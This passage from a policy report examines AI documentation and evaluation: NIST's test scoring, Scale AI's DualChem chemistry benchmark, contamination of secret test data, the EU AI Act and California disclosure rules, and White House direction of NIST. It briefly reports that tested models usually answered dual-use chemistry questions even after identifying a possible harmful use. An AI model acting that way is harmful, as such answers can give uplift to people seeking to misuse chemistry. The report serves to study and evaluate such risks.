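The 1,980 comes from 20 × 0.99 ÷ 0.01. A program that never raises an alarm misses every event and scores 1, so a useful model has to score below 1. The example model scored 0.069. With 3,000 sets of frames, a single false alarm would add at least 0.66 to the score, so the model apparently raised none and missed about 7% of the events.

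That is an impressive result if NIST used the final formula. But the specification also contains an earlier version of the cost, before rescaling, and it is unclear from the results page which version NIST reported. On the earlier scale, a program that never raises an alarm scores 0.01, so 0.069 would be far worse. NIST could resolve this by publishing the miss rate and the false alarm rate next to the score.

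### DualChem

Outside organisations can also build tests with NIST. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations for governments and businesses, published the DualChem benchmark under a research agreement with CAISI, which now uses the abbreviation CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that DualChem has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. The government chose the subject, and Scale contributed its experience in building tests.

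Scale tested about 30 leading models on the benchmark. They were generally right about half the time, and the best was right about 67% of the time. Their judgements often differed from those of experts on how serious the potential for misuse was. Even when a model identified a possible harmful use for a question, it usually answered. Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

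Sehwag said Scale also wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get. Accuracy on 600 questions is only indirect evidence of that, because a novice may not know what to ask or how to use a correct answer. A trial with people would measure uplift directly, but it would be slow to repeat for 30 models. DualChem could help evaluators decide which models to test in such a trial.

### Why test data must be guarded

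A template becomes more useful as more developers read it, but test questions that circulate widely can become useless because models may be trained on them. Suppose a model can answer 60% of new questions in some field. If its training data included 180 of a test's 600 questions with their answers, and the model memorised them, it would score (180 + 0.6 × 420) ÷ 600 = 72%. A buyer would learn nothing from the extra 12 points about how the model handles new questions. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that this kind of overfitting is a reason for governments to have their own tests and keep the data private.

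Test data is therefore not a public good the way a template is. One developer who trains on the questions can make them useless for everyone else, so their owner has to keep them from developers. NIST can make the scores a public good by publishing them. A government agency arguably has a stronger role here than it has with templates. Hugging Face showed that a company can spread a template, but developers and buyers both have to trust whoever holds a secret test. NIST doesn't sell models, and it lists acting as a neutral host among AITE's purposes.

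Keeping the data secret does not protect it completely. If a developer submits 20 equally good versions of a model and advertises the best score, luck alone could raise that score by up to about 3.5 percentage points on a 600-question test, assuming a true accuracy of 70%. Limiting submissions would reduce this effect. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the evaluator also has to send the questions there. NIST promises in its *FAQs* to protect data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for material that is sensitive but not secret. That can govern how NIST handles the data, but the developer's computers may keep a copy of every question.

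Somebody also has to keep paying for new questions. Four specialists separately inspected the labels for the quantum-dot test, and a replacement would need similar work. A template needs occasional revision too, but it stays usable after people have read it.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Princeton researchers found errors in τ-bench's answer key because they could examine its tasks, which outsiders can't do with AITE. NIST could let a few independent experts inspect the data under a confidentiality agreement, and publish each set of questions when retiring it. Developers could then check old scores, and researchers would get free practice material.

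### Comparable scores and useful scores

Everyone who uses a ready-made test accepts its designer's priorities. NIST assumes that a false alarm is 20 times as bad as a missed event, which is surprising because it warns in the same specification that a slow response to an emergency can lead to deaths. NIST explains that a dispatcher has to review each false alarm, but not why that should count for so much more than a missed event.

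Suppose a town is choosing between two systems and expects 100 events in every 10,000 sets of frames. One system misses 40 of the events and raises no false alarms. The other misses 5 but raises 99 false alarms. The town considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm, so its own formula multiplies the false alarm rate by 4.95 instead of 1,980.

| System | Miss rate | False alarm rate | NIST's score | The town's score |
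|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40% | 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Sensitive | 5% | 1% | 19.85 | 0.10 |

NIST's score makes the cautious system look far better, but the town would gladly review 99 false alarms to catch 35 more events. The town could work this out if NIST published both error rates. That would make AITE more useful to people with different priorities without making the results less comparable.

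Other mismatches are harder to correct. The videos are scripted, and the frames showing an event come from its start, middle and end. A real camera records continuously, so the town's system would first have to find those moments. NIST warns in its FAQs that users shouldn't expect similar performance on new data and tasks, although a larger collection of tests might eventually support some wider conclusions.

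If AITE had a relevant test, a hospital could use the public scores to rule out weak models and then evaluate the remaining two or three on its own records. The TEVV framework would be useful at the second stage, when the hospital decides what it needs to know. If it wants to know whether doctors make better decisions with the summaries, it needs a small uplift study.

AITE's role for data providers could reduce the conflict between comparability and fit. If a hospital association supplied suitable records and a realistic task, its members would get comparable results on records much closer to their own. The association would have to remove anything that could identify patients, pay doctors to write the correct answers, and persuade NIST to accept the dataset. It would also have to keep the records away from developers, including any member hospital building its own model.

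## Documentation that the law requires in the EU and California

NIST's templates and tests are voluntary for developers. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has required providers of general-purpose AI models to document their models since August 2, 2025. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task. The requirement also applies to foreign companies that put their models on the EU market.

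### Who receives each item

Regulators can ask for detailed technical documentation. Companies that build the model into their own products, which the Act calls downstream providers, must receive a shorter set of facts. Only a summary of the training data has to be public.

If a vendor builds a hospital's note summariser on another company's model, the vendor is a downstream provider and should receive documentation of the model's intended uses and how its provider cleaned the training data. The hospital has no right to this documentation unless it builds the system itself. The vendor may not be free to share it with the hospital, because recipients must respect trade secrets and other confidential information.

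Open-source providers don't have to prepare the documents for regulators and downstream companies if they publish the model's parameters, architecture and usage information under a free licence. This exception does not apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most advanced models. Every provider, open-source or not, must publish the summary of training data.

### The Model Documentation Form

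Two annexes to the EU AI Act list what the documentation must cover, but the Act contains no form. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) provides one in its transparency chapter. Signing the code is voluntary. Signatories promise to document everything in the form but may use a different layout.

Each row of the *Model Documentation Form* has boxes showing who may receive the answer: the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises these models), national authorities or downstream providers. Some recipients get a less precise answer than others.

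| Fact | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range, such as 50 to 100 billion | The same range |
| Computing power used in training | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
| How the provider cleaned the data | Description | Description | Description |
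| Hardware needed to run the model | Nothing | Nothing | Description |

Regulators see this documentation only if the AI Office requests it. The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, and may ask only for what is strictly necessary. Downstream providers receive the information intended for them without having to request it. They can also request anything else they need to understand the model's capabilities and limits, and normally get an answer within 14 days. Model providers must keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after a model's release.

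The form recommends a length for many answers, such as 20 words on architecture and 400 on the training process. A provider may list prohibited uses instead of intended ones, so a downstream company might learn only which uses are banned. The form handles missing energy figures well. If a provider can't estimate its energy use because a hardware or computing supplier withholds information, the provider may write "N/A" but should disclose what kind of information is missing.

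There is no row for test results. According to the text of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu, test results belong to an additional list for models with systemic risk, which a different chapter of the code covers. A downstream company that wants scores for a model without systemic risk has to ask for them and argue that it needs them.

### The public summary of training data

The law does supply a compulsory form for the public summary. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) says that the summary should help copyright holders and others exercise their rights. A secondary aim is to help companies judge how diverse a model's data are. The level of detail required depends on where the data came from.

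| Source of the data | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Free public datasets | Names and links for the large ones, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether the provider used any, and whether it was text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones that are publicly known, and a general description of the others |
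| Websites that the provider scraped | The crawler's name and behaviour, the period, the kinds of site and a list of the main domains |
| The provider's own users | Whether it used their conversations with the model or data from its other products, and which products |
| Output of other AI models | Names of the models if they are on the market, and otherwise some information about them |

A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that a provider trained on. A provider that trained on 8 trillion tokens (pieces of words) of public text must name each dataset with more than 240 billion tokens. It could leave a medical collection of 50 billion tokens unnamed in the general description, although a hospital would care more about that collection than about most of the larger datasets.

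Providers must list the top 10% of scraped domains, ranked by how much content they took from each. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If a large company and a small one each scraped 500,000 domains, the large one would list 50,000 and the small one 1,000. A publisher whose site isn't on the list can ask whether the provider used it, but the Commission only recommends that providers answer.

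The summary does not reveal the exact mix of sources. For text, providers report the amount of data by choosing one of three ranges, and the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The Commission says it set these limits to protect trade secrets. Its choices also encourage some kinds of secrecy, since a provider that licenses all its data is required to disclose almost nothing.

The Commission was more open than NIST about who influenced its template. It reported more than 430 responses to its first consultation and comments from 111 stakeholders on a later version. But Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, complain that the Commission did the final drafting in private, so they could not find out why it included some fields and left out others.

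### Enforcement and compliance

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to publish their summaries.

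Early compliance was poor. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched providers' websites, model repositories and technical reports. They found four summaries, for Hugging Face's SmolLM3, the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus models, SpeakLeash's Bielik from Poland and Bria AI's Bria 3.2. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, although many major providers had released updated models since the template appeared. Google and OpenAI had told the news outlet Euractiv that they were working on understanding the requirements. The three researchers may have missed a summary, since the template doesn't specify a single place to publish one, but a summary that is so hard to find is of little use to copyright holders.

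The researchers graded the four summaries, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, using 242 checks. Each check scored 0, 0.5 or 1, and important checks counted for more. Apertus scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, and Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33% and 25%. The Phi-4 document should have stated whether Microsoft had trained on public data, but instead it stated that the company follows the laws on personal information. The researchers were not sure that Microsoft meant the document as a legal summary.

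The grades measure how well a provider filled in the template, so a document with a high grade may still contain little information. Bria got full marks in most sections because it used only licensed data, and the template requires almost no detail about licensed data. The grades also don't measure whether the answers are true. The AI Office can check that a provider has completed the template correctly, but it will not check whether the provider trained on particular works.

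Enforcement has since begun. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, and asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The requests suggest that the Office now expects finished documents, but they don't show how many providers have finished theirs.

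Downstream companies can also complain to the AI Office about a provider's poor documentation, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026). Complaints could matter more than occasional inspections, because these companies notice when information they need is missing. But a small vendor may hesitate to report a supplier it depends on.

### One model under the EU forms and NIST's profile

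Apertus-70B, the largest Apertus model, is an open-source language model. If it meets the conditions for the Act's open-source exception, the Act requires only the public summary. The second column below shows what the Act would require if the Swiss AI Initiative had kept the model proprietary, assuming the model does not count as a systemic risk. The last column gives the designations in NIST's voluntary default model profile.

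| Item | EU documents for regulators and downstream companies | EU public summary | NIST default model profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Compulsory, with less detail for downstream companies | Compulsory | Recommended |
| Computing power used in training | Compulsory, for regulators only | Absent | No field of its own |
| Test results | Absent (compulsory only with systemic risk) | Absent | Recommended |
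| Licence | Compulsory | Absent | Required if outsiders can use the model under specific terms |
| Energy used in training | Compulsory, for regulators only | Absent | No field of its own |

The EU requires more disclosure, but most of it is not public. Someone choosing a model can learn about its training data from the public summary, but nothing about the other four items. A developer that followed all of NIST's recommendations would publish three of the five items, including test results, which the hospital needs most. But neither system requires test results for an ordinary model.

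NIST's template has no fields for computing power or energy. This omission is easier to defend there than in a law about public risks, because a hospital cannot use either figure to judge how well a model summarises notes. Developers can still report both figures under the training protocol or in a field they add. Researchers who study the environmental effects of AI would want a standard place for them, and NIST could adopt the definitions and units in the EU form.

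### TechOps, a template for whole systems

The AI Act has separate documentation duties for high-risk AI systems, which include some that affect people's safety or rights. These duties now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI in products that other EU rules already cover. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) provides free templates for data, models and applications to help companies prepare. The application template covers the whole system, including how its components fit together, who oversees it and what happens when it fails.

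Lucaj and colleagues link the documents to one another, which avoids much of NIST's difficulty over which components to include. The application template describes the complete system but refers to the model and data documents for details, so each team writes only about its own part. The hospital's vendor, for example, would describe the guardrail and the search tool, and link to the model provider's document for the rest. This works only if the provider's document exists and the vendor can read it.

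The researchers tried the templates on three real cases. The first was a dataset of skin tones from an online clothing company's customer photos. Its document shows that most customers have light skin, so other developers can tell that a system using the data might work less well for people with darker skin. The second was a model that traces a person's outline in a photo. Its document reports similar performance across genders and skin tones but a small difference between body shapes. The third was a system that watches construction sites for dangerous behaviour.

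The research team also interviewed 15 people, mostly researchers and developers in industry, along with a few managers and two legal scholars. The team revised the templates three times. Several participants complained that they would have to enter the same facts in more than one template, so the team colour-coded the parts of the application template that come from the other two. Some developers didn't see why they should record hyperparameters, so the team added examples, such as a loan model that rejects more applicants from disadvantaged groups after a company tunes it only for accuracy. Others wanted to know how much they could say without giving away trade secrets.

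Everyone except the two legal scholars was unfamiliar with at least some of the Act's documentation requirements. That is a good reason to list the relevant requirements next to each field, as the researchers did in the third revision. Users also worried that the templates were too long and said that in practice developers would mostly record what their software can log automatically.

These interviews give better evidence than comments on a draft, because the researchers could see where people got confused and change the text. But they mostly show writers' opinions. The researchers found some participants through earlier ones, and they did not measure how long the templates took to complete or whether readers made better decisions. No regulator took part, so it is unknown whether a completed set of templates would satisfy one, although Lucaj and colleagues describe such a set as sufficient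 for certifying compliance.

### California's list without a form

California passed AB 2013 in 2024. Since January 1, 2026, the law has required developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. It covers systems that produce text, images or other content, if they are available to Californians and were released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. Some security, aviation and defence systems are exempt.

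The law lists twelve subjects:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose
- the number of data points, which may be a general range
- the types of data points
- whether the data include anything under copyright, trademark or patent
- whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
- whether they include personal information
- whether they include aggregate consumer information
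- any cleaning or other processing, and its purpose
- when the data were collected
- when the developer first used the datasets
- whether the developer used synthetic data

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, but it doesn't supply a form. One developer can publish a table and another two paragraphs, and both can say they complied. A photographer who wants to compare ten image generators has to find each answer separately. The statute sets no penalty, so enforcement depends on other laws, such as California's unfair competition law.

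NIST's default dataset profile could provide most of the missing form. It has fields for sources, size, personal information, cleaning, collection dates and synthetic data, but not for the date of first use. Many of these fields are optional, but Amironesei and Dunietz specifically allow profiles for geographic areas with their own policy requirements. California or a trade association could write a profile that requires all twelve answers and adds a field for the date of first use.

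### What compulsion adds

A legal duty deals with the main weakness of voluntary templates, which is that companies can leave out what they want to hide. Judging by the 2025 transparency index, large developers are unlikely to publish facts about their training data voluntarily. But the first months of the EU's duty show that a law may not make them publish without enforcement. The Swiss AI Initiative and Hugging Face already favoured openness and might have published similar facts without a law. The better test will be what the six missing companies publish now that the Commission can fine them.

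The usual objection to compulsory documentation is that lawyers will write as little as they can. The Phi-4 document illustrates the risk, whether or not Microsoft meant it to satisfy the law. Vague questions make it easier to give minimal answers. Blankvoort and colleagues found that the template's free-text format led providers to answer differently, which made the summaries harder to compare. They wanted a more structured template.

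The EU template is strongest where providers must tick "yes" or "no", as when they report whether they trained on conversations with users. An evasive answer is easy to spot, and a false one could lead to a fine. NIST could use the same format in a voluntary template, for instance to ask whether anyone outside the company has tested the model.

The Commission published its template within a year of opening its consultation, and NIST took longer than that to produce a full draft, even though voluntary templates are supposed to adapt faster. The Commission can also revise its template without changing the Act. NIST's approach is more flexible in one respect, because hospitals or other groups can write a profile for their own needs without waiting for a government. The EU's template serves copyright holders fairly well, but a hospital can't add a question about clinical errors to it.

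Laws and technical standards can also work together. A law can list the facts a company must disclose, and a standard can set out how to measure and arrange them. California has so far listed the facts but has not set a standard for measuring or arranging them.

### Whether an ISO standard could meet EU duties

If SC 42 turns NIST's draft into an international standard, following it will not automatically satisfy the AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 53* gives a "presumption of conformity" only to providers that follow a European harmonised standard, which means that regulators assume they have met the duties the standard covers. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested, according to the definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu. European standards bodies often adopt ISO texts, so the NIST-derived standard could become a harmonised standard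 if the Commission requested it.

A document can conform to NIST's base template without covering training data, computing power or energy, all of which the EU AI Act requires. A European profile could add these fields and make them compulsory. It would also have to handle confidentiality, because NIST designed the template for public documents and most of the information the EU requires goes to selected recipients. The profile could not replace the public summary, for which the Act requires the AI Office's template.

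A provider doesn't have to wait for a harmonised standard. The law firm Taylor Wessing's guide, *Obligations on GPAI providers*, notes that companies may comply by other means if they can show the Commission that these are adequate. A company could therefore submit a NIST-style document with the missing facts added, but it would have to justify that document to the Commission, while a signatory to the code can use a ready-made form. Oliver and Bommasani also encourage signatories to follow established technical standards when they check and update their documentation. An ISO standard could serve this purpose even if the Commission never adopts it.

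A company that sells in both markets would probably find NIST's templates most useful for its internal records. It could keep one complete record under NIST's headings, with extra fields for the EU, and produce each required document from it. This would save work only if the definitions match. If the EU counts training data after filtering and the company's record counts it before, the company has to recalculate the figure.

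## What happens when the government directs its standards agency

A template saves developers and buyers work only once they have learned it, so it needs to stay roughly the same from year to year. NIST can't guarantee this, because it belongs to the Department of Commerce, whose secretary answers to the president. Since 2025 the Trump administration has removed "safety" from the name of NIST's AI testing centre, told NIST to cut topics from its risk framework and, according to press reports, stopped the centre from publishing assessments of models.

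### The terminology order

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*. The order requires federal agencies, as far as the law allows, to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. According to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, the order does not change statutes, regulations, contracts, grants or documents that agencies had already issued.

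SI also refers to the same technology as AI. The order defines SI using the definition of AI in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. A program that forecasts umbrella sales, which the statute classifies as AI, is therefore called "SI" in an agency's press release.

The statute could also change. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days (until November 28) to propose a legal definition of SI to Congress. Wiley expects the proposal to affect the laws that authorise NIST's work on AI standards. Congress may not cooperate. Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, guaranteed that from next year Congress would use "SI" only for language models at or near superhuman level (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).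 If Congress put such a narrow definition into NIST's statute, the agency's duties on training data and risk might cover only a few models.

Trump consulted the public through a social media poll, which is not how a standards organisation would do it. He proposed the new name at the UN General Assembly about a week before the order, then asked his followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". In *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to the first option and that the order cites no other consultation.

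### What NIST renamed

By the next afternoon, NIST had retitled its main page on AI, now called *Super intelligence*. It also posted a notice that it was updating its communications. NASA put a nearly identical notice on an explainer from 2024, which now has the title *What is Super Intelligence?*

| Item | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Testing centre | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |
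| Main topic page | Artificial intelligence | Super intelligence |
| Taxonomy of attacks | NIST AI 100-2 | SP 2400-102 |
| Guides to evaluation | NIST AI 800 series | SP 2400-801 for the newest draft |
| Risk framework | AI Risk Management Framework | Same name on the retitled topic page |

The centre's new full name appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which it wrote with the two security agencies in October. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published in November, has "SI" in its title but an ordinary internal report number rather than one from the new series. Other agencies have also been inconsistent. Giella found a State Department page that calls an initiative a flagship effort on super intelligence and then uses "AI" four times.

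Renumbering publications causes small practical problems. A hospital whose security policy cites NIST AI 100-2 now has to find out that the next edition is SP 2400-102. The new edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), is meant to establish a common language for describing attacks, but it refers to "SI systems", a term almost nobody outside the federal government uses. NIST kept "artificial intelligence" among the keywords, so people who search for the usual term should still find it.

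### A draft written for ISO

The documentation draft of July 2026 is a harder case because NIST wrote it to fit ISO's vocabulary, including the AI terms defined in ISO/IEC 22989. The order didn't require NIST to change a document it had already issued, and it is unclear whether NIST has done so. But the next version will be a new document. NIST used "SI" in both drafts it released in November, so it will probably use the term in that version too unless it finds a reason for an exception.

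NIST could reasonably argue that a text it proposes to a private committee should use that committee's terms. Federal agencies must normally prefer voluntary consensus standards to standards made only for government, and "SI" is so far a government term. In the roadmap for its 2023 risk framework, NIST also made it a priority to align its guidance with international standards, including ISO/IEC 22989. It is unclear whether the White House would accept this argument.

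If NIST did replace "AI" with "SI", it would do little damage to the templates. None of the root fields has "AI" in its name, so Halden's document about its translation model would look the same. Someone at INCITS/AI could change the rest of the text back in an afternoon.

The definitions would need more care. In slides from March, NIST (2026) observed that people use "AI" to mean many different systems. Its own risk framework defines an AI system as one that generates "outputs such as predictions, recommendations, or decisions". Because these are only examples, the definition clearly includes a program that draws pictures. The statute lists the same three outputs without "such as", so a lawyer could argue about whether a picture is any of them. A reader who met "SI system" in the revised draft might look up the order, follow it to the statute and apply a different scope from the one ISO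 intends. NIST could prevent this with a sentence stating that "SI" in the draft means what ISO/IEC 22989 calls AI.

The new term also already had a meaning, since AI companies typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts find the government's use of it more aspirational than accurate. The risk for templates is mostly that people who need them will stop reading, because a small company like Halden could easily assume that guidance on super intelligence is for somebody else.

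Dickey (2026), in *AI by any other name?*, advises companies to prepare for two vocabularies that may refer to the same systems in some settings but not all. Companies that sell to both federal and California agencies will need both, because Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered the state's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government does.

### Instructions on content

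The terminology order did not change the substance of NIST's guidance, but an earlier instruction sought to. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told NIST to revise the risk framework and remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST has been slow to finish the revision and may have been slow to start it. Eight months after the plan, NIST's slides of March 2026 still took their definition from version 1.0 of the framework.

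Such a revision by NIST could change what a company has to do to earn the legal defence that Texas ties to the framework, without any vote by the Texas legislature. The instruction may also make NIST more cautious about related subjects. An official who has to remove material on promoting diversity may hesitate to add guidance on testing whether a model steers home buyers by race, even though the two are different. There is no evidence that this happened with the benchmark guide, which civil rights groups criticised for including too little about discrimination.

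The same plan also gave NIST new work. It led to a May 2026 workshop on managing AI incidents, which had more than 400 participants, and to the report NIST published in November. NIST now intends to update its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents. The government therefore expanded NIST's guidance on one subject while ordering cuts on others.

### The testing centre's names and money

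NIST's testing centre has had three names in three years. The Commerce Department created it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at President Joe Biden's direction, and renamed it CAISI in June 2025. In explaining the new name, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that the centre would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" while keeping systems secure (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

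The work seems to have changed less than the names. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, cites two sources who said the centre was still testing leading models and doing research, as it had under Biden. In May the centre signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the White House's earlier emphasis on rapid innovation without guardrails.

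The centre's independence looks weaker. Transformer reports that in April the White House removed its newly chosen head, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because Burns had worked at Anthropic, which the administration disliked. In May the Commerce Department deleted the description of the new testing agreements from its website without explanation.

The centre is also small. Transformer puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years, so a third of the money is temporary. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. When OpenAI and Anthropic documented their newest models around that time, they listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found and none from CAISI. The difference could easily be due to funding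 as much as politics.

Congress could make the centre more stable. No law sets out its current responsibilities, so an administration can reassign them. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write them into law, raise the centre's funding to $20 million, and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. A separate draft bill would authorise $100 million. AI companies would still have no legal duty to follow the centre's advice.

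### The pause on public reports

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order on advanced AI and security. It directs the Treasury secretary and the heads of two security agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes the instruction as part of a fight inside the White House over who reviews powerful models and how much the public sees.

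The instruction apparently concerned assessments of particular models. NIST kept publishing guidance, including the documentation draft in July and the uplift draft in November. Results from joint work have also appeared, such as Scale AI's DualChem scores in October. It is unclear whether CAISI can publish its own assessments again.

A senator from the president's party objected to the pause. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He noted that its earlier research on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. When CAISI stops publishing such reports, hospitals and other buyers lose a public good.

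Security is still a good reason to withhold some results. Criminals can learn which model to use from a detailed report that a model can break into a certain kind of system. But officials could remove the dangerous details or delay the report until somebody fixes the flaw. Budd agreed with the administration's efforts to secure critical infrastructure but still wanted CAISI to publish. If the government published assessments of Chinese models and withheld those of American ones, foreign readers would have reason to doubt all of them.

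### How much direction is reasonable

Nobody elects NIST's staff, although their text can end up in state law and in contracts across the country. Voters can hold a president responsible for changing that text. This accountability is an argument for instructions like those in the AI Action Plan, which anyone could read and criticise. It is a much weaker argument for the pause on CAISI's reports, which the public learned about from unnamed sources. The argument also depends on the administration having one view, but in June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described a dispute over AI between the national cyber director and the Treasury.

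The administration's other main reason is innovation. Trump's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to burden companies with regulation. When the White House announced the terminology order, the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. NIST's templates fit that policy well because they are voluntary. It is harder to see how the new name helps innovation. The White House argues that "artificial" wrongly implies that the tools only copy human thinking, but the change makes extra work for companies that now have to track two terms.

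Critics worry more about trust. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that cuts to agencies, contradictory impulses on regulation and openness to outside interests undermine confidence in the government's oversight of AI. Foreign partners still work with NIST, however. The international network of government evaluators built its July guide on CAISI's draft, and a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute is a co-author of the taxonomy that refers to "SI systems". These partners seem to care more about the content than the label, so an instruction to remove content would test their trust more.

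### Whether a standards organisation protects a draft

Once INCITS/AI has the documentation draft, an order like September's can no longer change its wording, because such orders bind only the executive branch. Removing a field from a finished ISO standard would require other countries' standards bodies to agree. An order could still change NIST's benchmark guide and its taxonomy of attacks as long as NIST publishes them itself.

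The protection starts only at the handover, though. Before then, an administration could tell NIST to drop a field, and the committee might never learn that the field had existed. The administration could also cancel the pilot or move the staff who know the text to other work. After the handover, it could still tell NIST's representatives which changes to support, although they would be a small minority on the committee.

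The committee faces its own pressures. Technology companies are well represented on INCITS/AI, and BSA has already argued for publishing less about training data. In SC 42, some of the voting national bodies are government agencies, so other governments can also bring political pressure. No single country can impose its wording there, so the term "AI system" is fairly safe. A template field that most large developers dislike is more at risk, although a hospital would find that field more useful than the right term.

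NIST could make later changes easier to trace by keeping its final draft online, free and under a permanent number, so that anyone could compare it with what the committee adopted. A public list of the fields NIST added or removed, with the reason for each, would also make it harder to remove a field quietly, no matter who asked for the removal.
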